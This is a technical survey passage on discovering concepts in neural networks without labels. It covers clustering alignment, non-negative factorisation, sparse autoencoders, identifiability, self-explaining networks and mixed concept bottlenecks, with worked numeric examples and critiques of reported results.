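In GCExplainer, a person names each cluster after looking at five drawings, and edit distance cannot check whether the name is right. *GCI* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2023) turns each proposed name into a small computer program that takes a graph and returns true or false, such as "contains a hydroxyl group". The alignment between a name and a cluster is the share of the cluster's members for which the program returns true. If 36 of 40 molecules in a cluster contain a hydroxyl group, the alignment is 0.9. Alignment takes far less computation than edit distance, so it can cover the whole cluster instead of three drawings.

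They first tried it on artificial graphs whose concepts they knew. They coloured 1,000 graphs blue, red or yellow, with red and yellow sharing a class, and ran GCExplainer with three clusters. Each cluster aligned almost perfectly with one colour, and alignment was much lower when they moved 20% of the graphs to other clusters. In another test, half of the graphs were red, and 80% of the red graphs had a square attached. With two clusters, GCExplainer separated only the colours. With three, it also separated the red graphs with squares from those without. In both tests they chose the number of clusters to suit the known concepts, which a developer cannot do with real data.

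A further test included squares and purple nodes that were irrelevant to the task. GCExplainer's clusters matched these concepts too, with an alignment above 70%. Clustering can therefore find properties that the network does not need for its prediction, so a cluster that matches a concept well does not prove that the network uses that concept.

Kazhdan and colleagues then tested the prediction of whether molecules cross the blood-brain barrier. They wrote programs to detect six common chemical groups and the presence of an aromatic ring. A classifier that used only the outputs of these seven programs reached an area under the curve of 0.76, which they describe as close to the graph network's 0.88. However, guessing gives 0.5, so the seven properties provide (0.76 − 0.5)/(0.88 − 0.5) = 68% of the network's advantage over chance. The programs also work directly on the molecules and do not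 use the discovered clusters, so the score shows that chemists' concepts are useful for the task but does not show that GCExplainer found them.

The alignment scores for the clusters are harder to interpret. Hydroxyl groups, ketones and aromatic rings aligned strongly with some clusters both among molecules that cross the barrier and among those that do not, so these names cannot explain the difference. Chlorine seemed more informative because Kazhdan and colleagues report that it matched a cluster only among the molecules that cross. But in their appendix, they describe a cluster among the molecules that do not cross as an outlier molecule with chlorine and hydroxyl groups. The two statements conflict, and if they refer to the same cluster, the finding about chlorine may rest on a single molecule.

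Alignment can also be high just because a name fits almost every graph. If 85% of all the molecules contain a hydroxyl group, an alignment of 0.9 is barely better than the 0.85 expected from a random cluster. A developer can check for this by running the same program on the whole dataset and reporting the share of graphs that fit the name, along with the cluster's size, next to each alignment score.

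## Finding concepts as directions with matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders

Clustering assigns each image segment to only one concept, as with ACE and the patch of red and white stripes. Matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders instead represent concepts as directions, which they find without labels, so the same segment can score on several concepts.

### One equation for four methods

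Write the embeddings of many segments as the rows of a table A. A second table, D, has one row for each concept direction, and a third, Z, holds the codes, which are the amounts of each concept in each segment. The methods look for a Z and a D such that

A ≈ ZD.

Every embedding is therefore close to a weighted sum of the concept directions, with its codes as the weights, so each row of Z is a concept vector for one segment. The methods measure the error by summing the squared differences between the entries of A and ZD. K-means, principal component analysis (a standard way to summarise data with a few directions), non-negative matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders all fit this description, but they put different constraints on Z and D.

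| Method | Codes Z | Directions D |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | A single 1 per segment, 0 elsewhere | The cluster centres, without constraints |
| Principal components | Any numbers | Perpendicular to one another |
| Non-negative factorisation | No negative numbers | No negative numbers |
| Sparse autoencoder | No negative numbers, mostly zeros | Usually more directions than the embedding has entries |

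Suppose that the first entry of an embedding responds to red and the second to stripes, and a segment has the embedding (3, 1). K-means with the centres (4, 0) and (0, 4) assigns the segment to the nearer centre, (4, 0), at a distance of 1.4 rather than 4.2. The code is (1, 0) and the reconstruction is (4, 0), which loses the stripes. With the non-negative directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the code is (3, 1), which keeps both concepts and reconstructs the embedding exactly, because 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1).

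Principal components also reconstruct well, but their codes are harder to interpret. If the segments lie along the line between the two centres, with a mean of (2, 2), the first component is (0.71, −0.71). After subtracting the mean and multiplying by this component, a plain red segment at (4, 0) gets 2.83 and a plain striped one at (0, 4) gets −2.83. The component measures how much redder than striped a segment is, so a very red and very striped segment at (4, 4) gets 0. If the codes and directions contain no negative numbers, concepts can only add to an embedding, which makes it easier to interpret a code as the amount of something present.

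### CRAFT

A common way to compute a non-negative factorisation is to start from positive numbers and multiply them by correction factors. The factor for each entry of the codes Z is the matching entry of ADᵀ divided by the matching entry of ZDDᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. If the example starts with the code (1, 1), the factors are 3 and 1, and the code becomes (3, 1) in one step. In practice D is unknown too, so the program alternates between updating Z and D many times. Every factor is a ratio of non-negative numbers, so no entry can become negative.

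Thomas Fel and colleagues applied this factorisation to image classifiers in their method CRAFT. According to *FACE*, which builds on CRAFT, the procedure works as follows:

1. Cut crops out of images of one class and compute their embeddings.
2. Factorise the embeddings without negative numbers. In its own experiments, *FACE* used 25 directions for each class.
3. Factorise again to split broad concepts into narrower ones.
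4. Rank the concepts by their Sobol indices.

A Sobol index is the share of the variation in an output that one input causes. To compute it, a program changes the codes at random and records how the class score varies. Suppose the score is 2 × red + stripes, and both codes vary independently over the same range. Red then causes four times as much variance as stripes, so their indices are 0.8 and 0.2. The TCAV score would be 1 for both concepts, because a small step along either direction always raises the class score.

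### Keeping the concepts faithful to the classifier

A classifier can give a very different output for a reconstructed embedding even when the reconstruction error is small. Suppose a classifier distinguishes trains from buses with the logit 100e₂ − 2, where e₂ is the second entry of the embedding. If e₂ is 0.05, the logit is 3 and the probability of "train" is 0.95. A factorisation that reconstructs e₂ as 0 adds only 0.0025 to the squared error, but the logit falls to −2 and the probability to 0.12.

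*FACE* reports this kind of failure in a real network. The test used images that a ResNet-34 classifier had identified correctly and replaced each embedding with its reconstruction. With CRAFT's factorisation, accuracy on the class "train" fell to 40%. The remedy is to add a second term to the quantity that the factorisation minimises:

½‖A − ZD‖² + λ KL(p‖q).

The first part is half the squared error. In the second, p is the classifier's probabilities on the original embeddings and q is its probabilities on the reconstructed ones. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over the classes, weighted by p. It is zero when p and q match. If p is (0.9, 0.1) and q is (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.25 = 0.23, although the most likely class is the same. The multiplicative updates do not work with this extra term, so the program takes ordinary gradient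 steps and then sets any negative entry to zero.

The table shows results for ten ImageNet classes. ICE is an earlier method that also uses non-negative factorisation. The insertion score measures how quickly accuracy recovers as concepts are added back to a blank embedding, and the deletion score measures how quickly accuracy falls as concepts are removed. Both start with the most important concepts, and higher is better for both.

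| Method | Squared error | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |

ICE reconstructs the embeddings best but preserves the predictions worst, which supports the argument that reconstruction error is a poor guide to how well a method preserves predictions. The extra term gives only slightly lower divergence than CRAFT on this network, but much lower divergence on MobileNetV2 (0.221 against 0.400).

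The theory behind the new term guarantees that the absolute differences between p and q add up to at most √(2 × KL), which is a weak limit at these values. For a divergence of 0.220, the limit is 0.66, so on average up to a third of the probability could move from one class to another. On CelebA faces, where the classifier had only four classes, the divergence was 0.021 and the limit is 0.20. *FACE* also argues that the extra term makes the classifier behave almost linearly around the reconstruction. But a limit on the difference between two predictions does not determine how the prediction changes when someone edits a code.

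The insertion and deletion scores are somewhat biased towards the new method, because they measure the classifier's accuracy and only this method used the classifier's predictions in its search. The tests also used only images that the classifier had identified correctly, so they do not show whether the concepts explain its mistakes. Nobody tested whether people find the new concepts as easy to recognise as CRAFT's. For photographs of people with grey hair, CRAFT's top concept was the hair, while the new method's was facial features. *FACE* takes this as a sign that the network really relies on the face. That may be right, but the deletion scores on the face data were 0.635 and 0.604, a small difference given that CRAFT's score varied by 0.036 between runs.

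The weight λ also needs tuning for each dataset. A value of 0.00001 worked well on ImageNet and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, where values of 1,000 and above made the concepts much less faithful. On the faces, the scores kept improving as λ increased to about 100,000.

### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT and its successor search for concepts one class at a time, as ACE does, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a single set of directions for a whole dataset. It is a small network trained to turn an embedding into codes and rebuild the embedding from them.

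The version used by Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, has two layers. For an embedding a, the first layer computes the codes z = ReLU(Wa), where W is a matrix of learned weights and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second layer multiplies each code by its concept direction and adds up the results, giving zD. Training minimises

‖zD − a‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

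The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises large codes, which pushes most of them to zero. There are far more codes than entries in the embedding, so the network can learn many specific concepts and use only a few for each image. Principal component analysis, by contrast, returns at most as many directions as the embedding has entries.

With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and λ = 0.1, the code (3, 1) reconstructs the earlier embedding (3, 1) exactly, and the penalty is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. If we add a third direction, (0.95, 0.32), which points almost exactly towards the embedding, a code of 3.16 on this direction alone gives nearly the same reconstruction with a penalty of 0.32. If red stripes are common, training may therefore give them a direction of their own. The code for "red" would then be zero on a red-striped segment, so a zero does not necessarily mean that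 the concept is absent.

The penalty also makes codes slightly too small. For the embedding (3, 0) and the direction (1, 0), the loss is (z − 3)² + 0.1z, which is lowest at z = 2.95. A variant called TopK avoids this by keeping a fixed number of the largest codes and setting the rest to zero. With the penalty, developers have to fix the length of the directions. Otherwise the network could double every direction and halve every code, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged and halves the penalty.

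A trained autoencoder is a concept encoder, because its first layer computes the codes of a new image in one step. Non-negative factorisation requires a search for the best codes of each new image, with D kept fixed. This search is slower but can be more accurate. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, describe the autoencoder's first layer as an approximation to such a search.

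### Giving a direction a name

People can name a direction by looking at the crops or images with the highest codes, as they do with clusters. Rao and colleagues automated this step. They trained their autoencoder without labels on CLIP embeddings of the pictures in CC3M, a large collection of captioned images from the web. They then gave each direction the word with the most similar CLIP embedding from a list of 20,000 common English words, much as Prasse and colleagues named their clusters. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the word "red" at (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.96 and "striped" at (0, 1) would have 0.8, so the name would be "red". The formula in their paper selects the lowest similarity by mistake, but the description in the text is correct.

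Every direction gets a name this way, even if no word fits. In a user study, Rao and colleagues took concepts with high, medium and low similarity to their names and showed people the images with the highest codes for each concept. Participants found the autoencoder's concepts more consistent than CLIP's own units. The concepts became less consistent as the similarity fell, and many in the lowest group did not correspond to anything recognisable. Similarity to the name is therefore useful for discarding at least the worst concepts.

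The word list also limits which names the directions can get. The autoencoder had learned two directions that both got the name "bridges". When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each direction got the correct name. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges. A reader who saw "lisbon" among the reasons for a prediction could easily conclude that the model recognises the city.

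The results were less encouraging when the researchers tested the named directions on SUN Attributes, a set of scene photographs whose attributes people have labelled. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. The named directions scored 18.3 out of 100, while searching for images with the attributes' CLIP embeddings, with no discovery step, scored 22.0. The directions were not learned from this dataset, which explains some of the difference, but both scores are low.

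### Turning directions into a bottleneck

To build a concept bottleneck model, Rao and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the codes, with a penalty that keeps most weights close to zero. They used the same autoencoder for four image datasets. With CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder, the model reached 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for a linear classifier on the embeddings and 75.4% for Oikarinen's label-free model. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, both it and the linear classifier reached 55.1%. High accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts are good, as the experiments with random words showed.

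Their test of interventions is more informative. They trained a model with only five concepts per class on pictures in which every land bird had a land background and every water bird a water background, then tested it on pictures that mixed birds and backgrounds. Removing every concept unrelated to birds raised accuracy on water birds over land from 57.5% to 71.3%, while removing the bird concepts instead lowered it to 28.8%. The model therefore relied heavily on the concepts identified as bird-related to recognise birds. But accuracy on water birds over water was still 91.4% after the unrelated concepts were removed, so some of the bird concepts probably respond to the background too.

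An autoencoder can have thousands of directions, and a person cannot check them all. *AnyBottle*, which builds a short list of concepts one at a time, starts from 8,192 directions for images. The unrestricted classifier that guides the selection is called the teacher. Each round has these steps:

1. Fit the teacher's outputs as well as possible with a weighted sum of the concepts selected so far. The part that remains unexplained is the residual.
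2. Take the images with the largest residuals and find the patches that matter to the teacher but not to the current bottleneck.
3. List the unselected concepts that are active on these patches.
4. Add the concept whose codes best match the residual, and train the bottleneck again.

To score a concept in the last step, the program multiplies each of its codes by the matching residual, adds the products and divides the sum by the Euclidean norm of the codes. Suppose the residuals for "chainsaw" on four images are 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0. A "toothed chain" concept with the codes (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 1.7/1.41 = 1.20. A "metal" concept with the codes (1, 1, 1, 1) scores only 1.7/2 = 0.85, because it is also active on the two images with residuals of 0. On a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, the method added a toothed-chain concept in round 11 and recognised chainsaws better afterwards.

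Once the selection ends, the program trains the final classifier with nested dropout. At each training step it picks a random position in the list of selected concepts and sets every later concept to zero. The classifier therefore learns to make predictions from any number of concepts, taken in order from the start of the list, so it can stop early on easy images. It needed two concepts to identify a gorilla with over 90% confidence, but 14 to reach 95% on a difficult picture of a polar bear.

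The table compares this selection with picking directions at random. The gap is the bottleneck's accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points, with every class counting equally.

| Dataset | Selected: concepts | Selected: gap | Random: concepts | Random: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 easy ImageNet classes | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| 15 kinds of machine | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
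| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

On five of the six datasets, random directions gave almost the same accuracy, so the main advantage of the selection is that it needed far fewer concepts. The images that activate a selected concept also resemble one another more, with an average consistency score of 0.362 against 0.272 for random directions. On the skin lesion dataset, the selection made a large difference to accuracy, but it returned 447 concepts, which is still a lot for a doctor to check.

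A short list of directions can be named more carefully. *AnyBottle* uses an automated agent that can generate or edit pictures to test a concept, for example by changing an object's colour and checking whether the code changes. This would be impractical for thousands of directions. However, nobody checked the agent's names in these experiments, and the paper recommends that people do so.

The bottleneck also inherits the teacher's faults. If the teacher uses a ruler in the photograph to recognise a lesion, the selection will favour a direction that represents the ruler. The selection also cannot add a concept that the autoencoder never learned, and it works poorly with a weak teacher. In a test on sentences from medical abstracts, one teacher was right only about 28% of the time. The bottleneck reached 43.8%, but a linear classifier on the autoencoder's codes reached 70.9%, so the selection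 had left out most of the useful information.

### Why two runs can return different directions

The data do not always determine the directions. Take three segments with the embeddings (3, 1), (2, 1) and (5, 2). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct them exactly, and so do (1, 0) and (1, 1), with the codes (2, 1), (1, 1) and (3, 2). Both solutions are non-negative, but they give different concepts. If the axes stand for "red" and "striped", the direction (0, 1) means "striped" and (1, 1) means "red and striped". The extra term in *FACE* does not favour either solution, because both reconstruct the embeddings exactly and so lead to the same predictions.

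A fourth segment at (0, 3), with stripes and no red, would rule out the second pair of directions, because they could reconstruct it only with the code (−3, 3), which contains a negative number. Examples that show one concept without the others therefore help to determine the directions.

In statistics, a model is identifiable if only one set of hidden quantities could have produced the data, ignoring differences that do not matter. For concepts, these differences are the order in which the method lists them and the scale of their codes. Squires and Ravikumar prove a general theorem for testing identifiability. A method assumes something about the form of the codes, such as that they are non-negative, and about how they relate to the embeddings, such as that the relationship is linear. The concepts are identifiable if the only ways to rewrite one set of codes as another while keeping both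 assumptions true are reordering and rescaling.

In the example, the rewriting rule subtracts the second code from the first, which turns (3, 1) into (2, 1). The relationship stays linear, and the codes stay non-negative as long as every segment is at least as red as it is striped. The segment at (0, 3) breaks that condition, which rules out this rewriting.

With their theorem, Squires and Ravikumar recover a 2006 result by Michal Aharon and colleagues about sparse codes. It says that the directions are unique, apart from order and scale, under these conditions:

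- Every embedding is exactly a weighted sum of at most s directions.
- Every combination of up to s concepts occurs in the data, in continuously varying amounts.
- Any 2s of the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.
- The method knows the exact distribution of the embeddings, as if it had unlimited data.

The number 2s comes from comparing two codes. If two different codes produced the same embedding, their difference would have at most 2s non-zero entries and would produce the embedding zero. Linear independence rules this out, so each embedding has only one code.

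Real images are unlikely to meet all of these conditions. Some combinations of concepts never occur. For example, no bird has a hummingbird's beak and a duck's feet. Embeddings are also, at best, roughly a sum of a few directions. Squires and Ravikumar leave open what happens when the assumptions are only approximately true.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not enforce the third condition during training, but a developer can check it afterwards. An exact check takes far too long for thousands of directions, so a standard shortcut uses μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. Any set of fewer than 1 + 1/μ directions is linearly independent. With μ = 0.05, the limit is 21, which is enough for up to ten concepts per embedding. With μ = 0.5, the limit is 3, which covers only embeddings that contain a single concept. Closely related concepts, such as the two kinds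 of bridge, could easily have directions that similar. Passing the check rules out only other sets of directions that meet the same conditions.

Squires and Ravikumar cite 2025 studies by Patrick Leask and colleagues and by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, which found that, in practice, autoencoders trained on the same data with different random starting points can learn different features. This affects interventions as well as the names given to features. If the direction for "red" differs between runs, setting "red" to zero changes the embedding differently in each run.

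Some published results vary little between runs, but this does not show that the runs find the same directions. Over five runs on the face data, the divergence between the original and the reconstructed predictions had a mean of 0.110 and a standard deviation of 0.066 for CRAFT on ResNet-34, compared with 0.021 and 0.001 for *FACE*. *FACE* computes its starting point from A, which may explain part of this consistency. In *AnyBottle*, three runs selected 34 ± 2 concepts for the easy ImageNet classes and 447 ± 30 for the skin lesions, but two runs could each select 34 concepts and have few in common.

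A developer can compare directions by training the same method several times and matching each direction in one run with the most similar direction in another. If the first run returns (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the second returns (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), the best similarities are 1.00 and 0.71. With a threshold of 0.9, only the first direction reappears. Keeping only the directions that reappear in most runs gives a more dependable set, but may discard rare concepts that the method finds only occasionally.

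## Learning concepts without labels while training for the task

Matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders extract concepts from a network that is already trained. Developers can instead train the concept encoder and the task predictor together, using task labels but no concept labels, and add losses intended to make the concept scores readable. The model then uses the concepts to make its predictions, but people still have to work out what each concept means.

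### Self-explaining neural networks

The best-known design of this kind comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They start from linear regression, which multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Their model replaces the input numbers with concept scores and lets the weights change from one input to the next. It has three parts:

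- The concept encoder turns the input into a small number of concept scores.
- The relevance network computes a weight for each concept, called its relevance, from the same input.
- The aggregation function combines the scores and relevances, usually by multiplying each pair and adding the products.

Suppose a picture of a handwritten digit has concept scores (0.9, 0.1), and the relevances of those concepts for the class "7" are (2, −1). The logit for "7" is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7. The first concept contributes 1.8 and the second −0.1, so removing the first from the sum would lower the logit to −0.1, and removing the second would raise it to 1.8.

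This is not a concept bottleneck model in the sense used here, because the relevances also depend on the input. Another picture with the same concept scores but relevances of (−1, 2) would get a logit of −0.7. In the extreme case, the encoder could output (1, 1) for every picture, and the relevance network alone would determine the logit. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that, without further constraints, such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

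### Stability, reconstruction and sparsity

One constraint is a stability loss, which discourages the relevances from changing sharply between similar inputs. If the relevances were constant, a small change in the input could affect the prediction only through the concept scores. The loss measures the departure from this:

‖∇F(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖,

where F(x) is the logit, θ(x) holds the relevances and J(x) lists how steeply each concept score changes with each input number.

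Suppose the input is a single number, and the two concept scores are 0.9 and 0.1, with slopes of 0.5 and −0.2. If the relevances were constant at 2 and −1, the logit's slope would be 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2. If the first relevance is still 2 at this input but rises with a slope of 3, the logit's slope is 1.2 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.9, and the loss is the difference, 2.7. The loss can miss some changes in the relevances. If they have slopes of 1 and −9, they change the logit's slope by 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 and −9 × 0.1 = −0.9, which cancel, so the loss is zero although the second relevance is changing quickly.

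The reconstruction loss measures how well a decoder rebuilds the input from the concept scores. It penalizes an encoder that always outputs (1, 1), because the decoder can't rebuild different pictures from identical scores. A sparsity penalty encourages the encoder to describe each input with few concepts.

As with clusters and directions, people interpret a concept by looking at its highest-scoring examples. In a model trained on handwritten digits, the examples for one concept mostly showed diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s, and those for another showed stylised 2s. In a model trained on CIFAR-10, the concepts mainly captured colours and patterns such as stripes. When this model mistook a deer for a ship, its explanation suggested that the blue background was responsible.

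On the digits, the stability loss lowered accuracy only slightly, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at its strongest setting. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 78.56%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe as on par with models of its size. Their experiments on tabular data, such as records for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, used the raw inputs as concepts, so those results support the stability loss but are not evidence that the model can learn good concepts.

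### Why a unit need not match a human concept

None of these losses compares a unit with a concept that people use. Suppose the scores (0.9, 0.1) stand for "diagonal stroke" and "loop". If the encoder replaces the first score with the sum of both, the scores become (1.0, 0.1). If the relevances become (2, −3), the logit is still 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7. The decoder can recover the original first score by subtracting the second, so it can rebuild the picture equally well. The stability loss doesn't change because the new relevances exactly undo the mixing of the scores.

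Only the sparsity penalty can distinguish the two versions. If the penalty is the sum of the scores, it rises from 1.0 to 1.1, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola weighted it by only 0.00002. The mixed unit is harder to name. If its top examples all showed strong diagonal strokes, a person would name the unit after those and miss the loops.

The extra losses can still help. In *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021) trained a related model on CIFAR-10 with and without a decoder. Without the decoder, accuracy was slightly higher, but the top images for each concept no longer shared an obvious property. They judged the images by eye, on one small dataset.

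### Concepts from short excerpts of text

*EDUCE* (Bouchacourt and Denoyer, 2019) trains a text classifier with a loss meant to directly keep each concept coherent. For each of ten concepts, the model selects one excerpt of 3 to 10 consecutive words and decides from it whether the concept is present. A linear classifier then predicts the text's category from the ten resulting zeros and ones.

During training, a second classifier receives the excerpts for the concepts marked as present and predicts which concept each excerpt came from. If it gives the right concept a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22, while guessing uniformly among ten concepts gives 2.30. Training can lower this loss by making the excerpts for one concept similar to each other and different from those for other concepts.

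Bouchacourt and Denoyer tested the model on DBpedia, which contains encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, and on AGNews, which contains news articles in four. To measure coherence, they trained a new classifier on some of the selected excerpts and recorded how often it assigned the rest to the right concept.

| Model | DBpedia: texts right | DBpedia: excerpts right | AGNews: texts right | AGNews: excerpts right |
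|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 98.8% | – | 92.1% | – |
| Concepts, no extra loss | 97.4% | 25.9% | 88.2% | 31.0% |
| Concepts with sparsity penalty | 96.5% | 44% | 86.3% | 56% |
| EDUCE | 97.0% | 82.4% | 87.5% | 78% |

The concept loss made the excerpts much easier to tell apart and lowered accuracy by less than one point. But a classifier can tell excerpts apart by features that people wouldn't consider concepts. One DBpedia concept selected "is a genus of crane fly" and "was a montenegrin serb boxer", which share little beyond their grammatical form. Ten yes-or-no values allow 1,024 combinations, so the model can give each of the 14 categories its own combination whatever the concepts mean.

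A test on beer reviews gives better evidence that some units match human concepts. The model learned from 260,000 reviews to predict ratings for appearance, smell, palate and taste, plus an overall rating. People had marked which sentences in 994 other reviews discussed each aspect, and the model never saw these marks in training. Of the text selected for one concept, 97% came from passages about appearance, and the excerpts described the beer's colour and foam. For another concept, 92% came from passages about smell.

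Only five of the ten concepts had more than half of their text in a single aspect. Some of the others were easy to understand, such as one that collected general praise like "damn good beer", but another mostly picked out bottle sizes and dates. The task labels probably helped a great deal, because the model had to predict a separate rating for each of the four aspects. Training on a single overall rating would put less pressure on the model to separate smell from appearance.

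### Clusters that form during training

GCExplainer clusters the node embeddings of a graph network after training. In *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks*, Magister, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) move the clustering into the network with a layer called the Concept Encoder Module, so the task loss can change the clusters.

The module first applies the softmax function, which converts a node's embedding into positive numbers that sum to 1. For example, it turns (−1.2, 2.3) into (0.03, 0.97) and (2.2, 1.8) into (0.60, 0.40). Rounding at 0.5 then gives the patterns (0, 1) and (1, 0). Nodes with the same pattern share a concept, so these two nodes belong to different concepts. The full method also rescales the numbers before rounding, so several of them can exceed 0.5. Ten entries allow up to 1,024 patterns, so the user sets only an upper limit on the number of concepts.

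However, the task predictor receives the unrounded numbers. Two nodes with (0.60, 0.40) and (0.99, 0.01) would have the same pattern and therefore the same concept name, but the predictor could treat them differently, which is a form of leakage.

Magister and colleagues report accuracy close to that of ordinary graph networks on the seven datasets from the GCExplainer tests, and about 8 points higher on one dataset. Completeness was up to about 12 points higher than GCExplainer's, but lower on the Reddit discussions. The module also found rare patterns, such as a house attached to the base graph by its roof.

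The completeness comparison favours the module, because it often produced many clusters. Correcting concepts raised accuracy above 98% on the artificial graphs and by up to about 10 points on the real ones. Researchers know which structure each node belongs to in the artificial graphs, but not in the molecules and Reddit discussions, so corrections there depend on someone's judgement of which cluster is right. Magister and colleagues say their main limitation is that each node can have only one concept.

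### Comparing learned units with human labels

Sarkar and colleagues compared training with and without concept labels in the same network. Their concept encoder is a side branch that the main prediction does not pass through. A second classifier predicts the class from the concept scores, and a loss penalises differences between its prediction and the main one. After training without concept labels, the two predictions agreed on 97.5% of the bird images but only 90.2% of the ImageNet images, so the concepts cannot explain the main prediction for about one ImageNet image in ten.

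Sarkar and colleagues measured the distance between the learned bird concept scores and the human attribute labels. It was 1.34 for a self-explaining network, 1.29 for their model trained without concept labels and 1.14 for their model trained with them. The small improvement of the unlabelled model over the self-explaining network is weak evidence that its concepts match the human ones, because an unlabelled unit has no attribute assigned to it and the distance depends on how units and attributes are paired.

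The clearest evidence that concepts learned without labels don't match human-labelled ones comes from driving scenes. In *C-SENN*, Sawada and Nakamura (2022) trained a self-explaining network to predict whether a car can go forward, stop, turn right or turn left. They replaced the reconstruction loss with one that encourages similar concept scores for images with the same correct actions, and added another that reduces duplication between units. Their model had 21 unlabelled concepts, the same as the number of human-labelled concepts in the dataset, such as "green light".

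The learned concepts had little correlation with the human labels, but the model's average F1 score over the four actions was 0.618, slightly higher than the 0.610 of a bottleneck trained on the labels. That bottleneck was better at "forward" and "turn left". In saliency maps, one unit appeared to respond to the right-hand sides of objects and another to their bases. Sawada and Nakamura suggest that such units could reveal useful concepts that the annotators missed. This is possible, but nobody tested whether drivers would recognise them.

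### Labelled and unlabelled units in one layer

A developer who has labels for only some concepts can assign each of those concepts to a unit and leave other units free. Sawada and Nakamura (2022) did this with the bird images in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, using a layer with 112 labelled units and up to 144 unlabelled ones. The species loss applies to all the units, while the concept loss applies only to the labelled ones.

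They also replaced the decoder, which needs too many parameters for large images. A small network, the discriminator, receives a set of unlabelled concept scores and an embedding, and predicts whether both came from the same photograph. The scores must therefore retain some information about the photograph, but they don't have to describe every pixel.

| Units in the layer | Species wrong | Concept error |
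|---|---|---|
| 112 labelled | 19.9% | 0.031 |
| 256 unlabelled | 19.1% | 0.053 (probe) |
| 112 labelled, 16 unlabelled | 18.3% | 0.028 |
| 112 labelled, 144 unlabelled | 17.7% | 0.028 |

The mixed layers had the lowest species error and slightly better concept predictions. The species improvement may not come entirely from the unlabelled units, because the mixed models also use a relevance network that receives the photograph's embedding, whereas the ordinary bottleneck predicts species from its concepts alone.

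The 256 unlabelled units identified species slightly better than the 112 labelled ones, so a model with both kinds could predict species well without using its labelled units at all. For example, if the labelled unit "red wing" has a score of 0.9 and a weight of 0, and an unlabelled unit has a score of 0.8 and a weight of 5, the species logit is 4.0. If a birdwatcher changes the wing score to 0, the logit is still 4.0.

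Both losses can be low in such a model. The concept loss trains the red-wing score to match its label, but nothing makes the task predictor use that score. The unlabelled units are easier to adapt to the task because they don't have to match concept labels. The same problem appeared in Espinosa Zarlenga's mixed models, where correcting concepts helped a model with 500 unlabelled units only if its training included an extra loss for corrections.

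### Known and discovered concepts in language models

In 2026, the company Guide Labs applied a mixed layer to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a module between the main network and the output layer that rebuilds each embedding as a sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports about 33,000 known and 100,000 discovered concepts.

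An automated pipeline produced the labels for the known concepts. It extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from documents, merged them into the list of known concepts, and trained a model to label passages of text. That model annotated over a trillion tokens (words and word fragments). These labels make training at this scale possible, but they can contain the annotating model's mistakes.

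The output layer multiplies the sum by fixed weights, so a reader can split every logit exactly among the known concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual. If these contribute 1.2, 2.5 and 0.3 to a logit of 4.0, then 70% of that logit comes from the discovered concepts and the residual, which have no concept labels.

Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module added a small, fixed overhead as they increased training computation. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of comparable open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. Larger models predicted the known concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. Relying less on the residual helps a reader only if the model uses known concepts instead, because discovered concepts still need names.

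*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) tested whether Steerling's concepts control its output. Suppressing a group of related concepts reduced the probability of the words associated with the group almost to zero, and injecting the group raised that probability to about the level of an ordinary concept bottleneck. This is good evidence that Steerling uses these concepts. The comparison with other models is less exact, because the injections acted on early layers in Steerling but only on concept scores in the other models.

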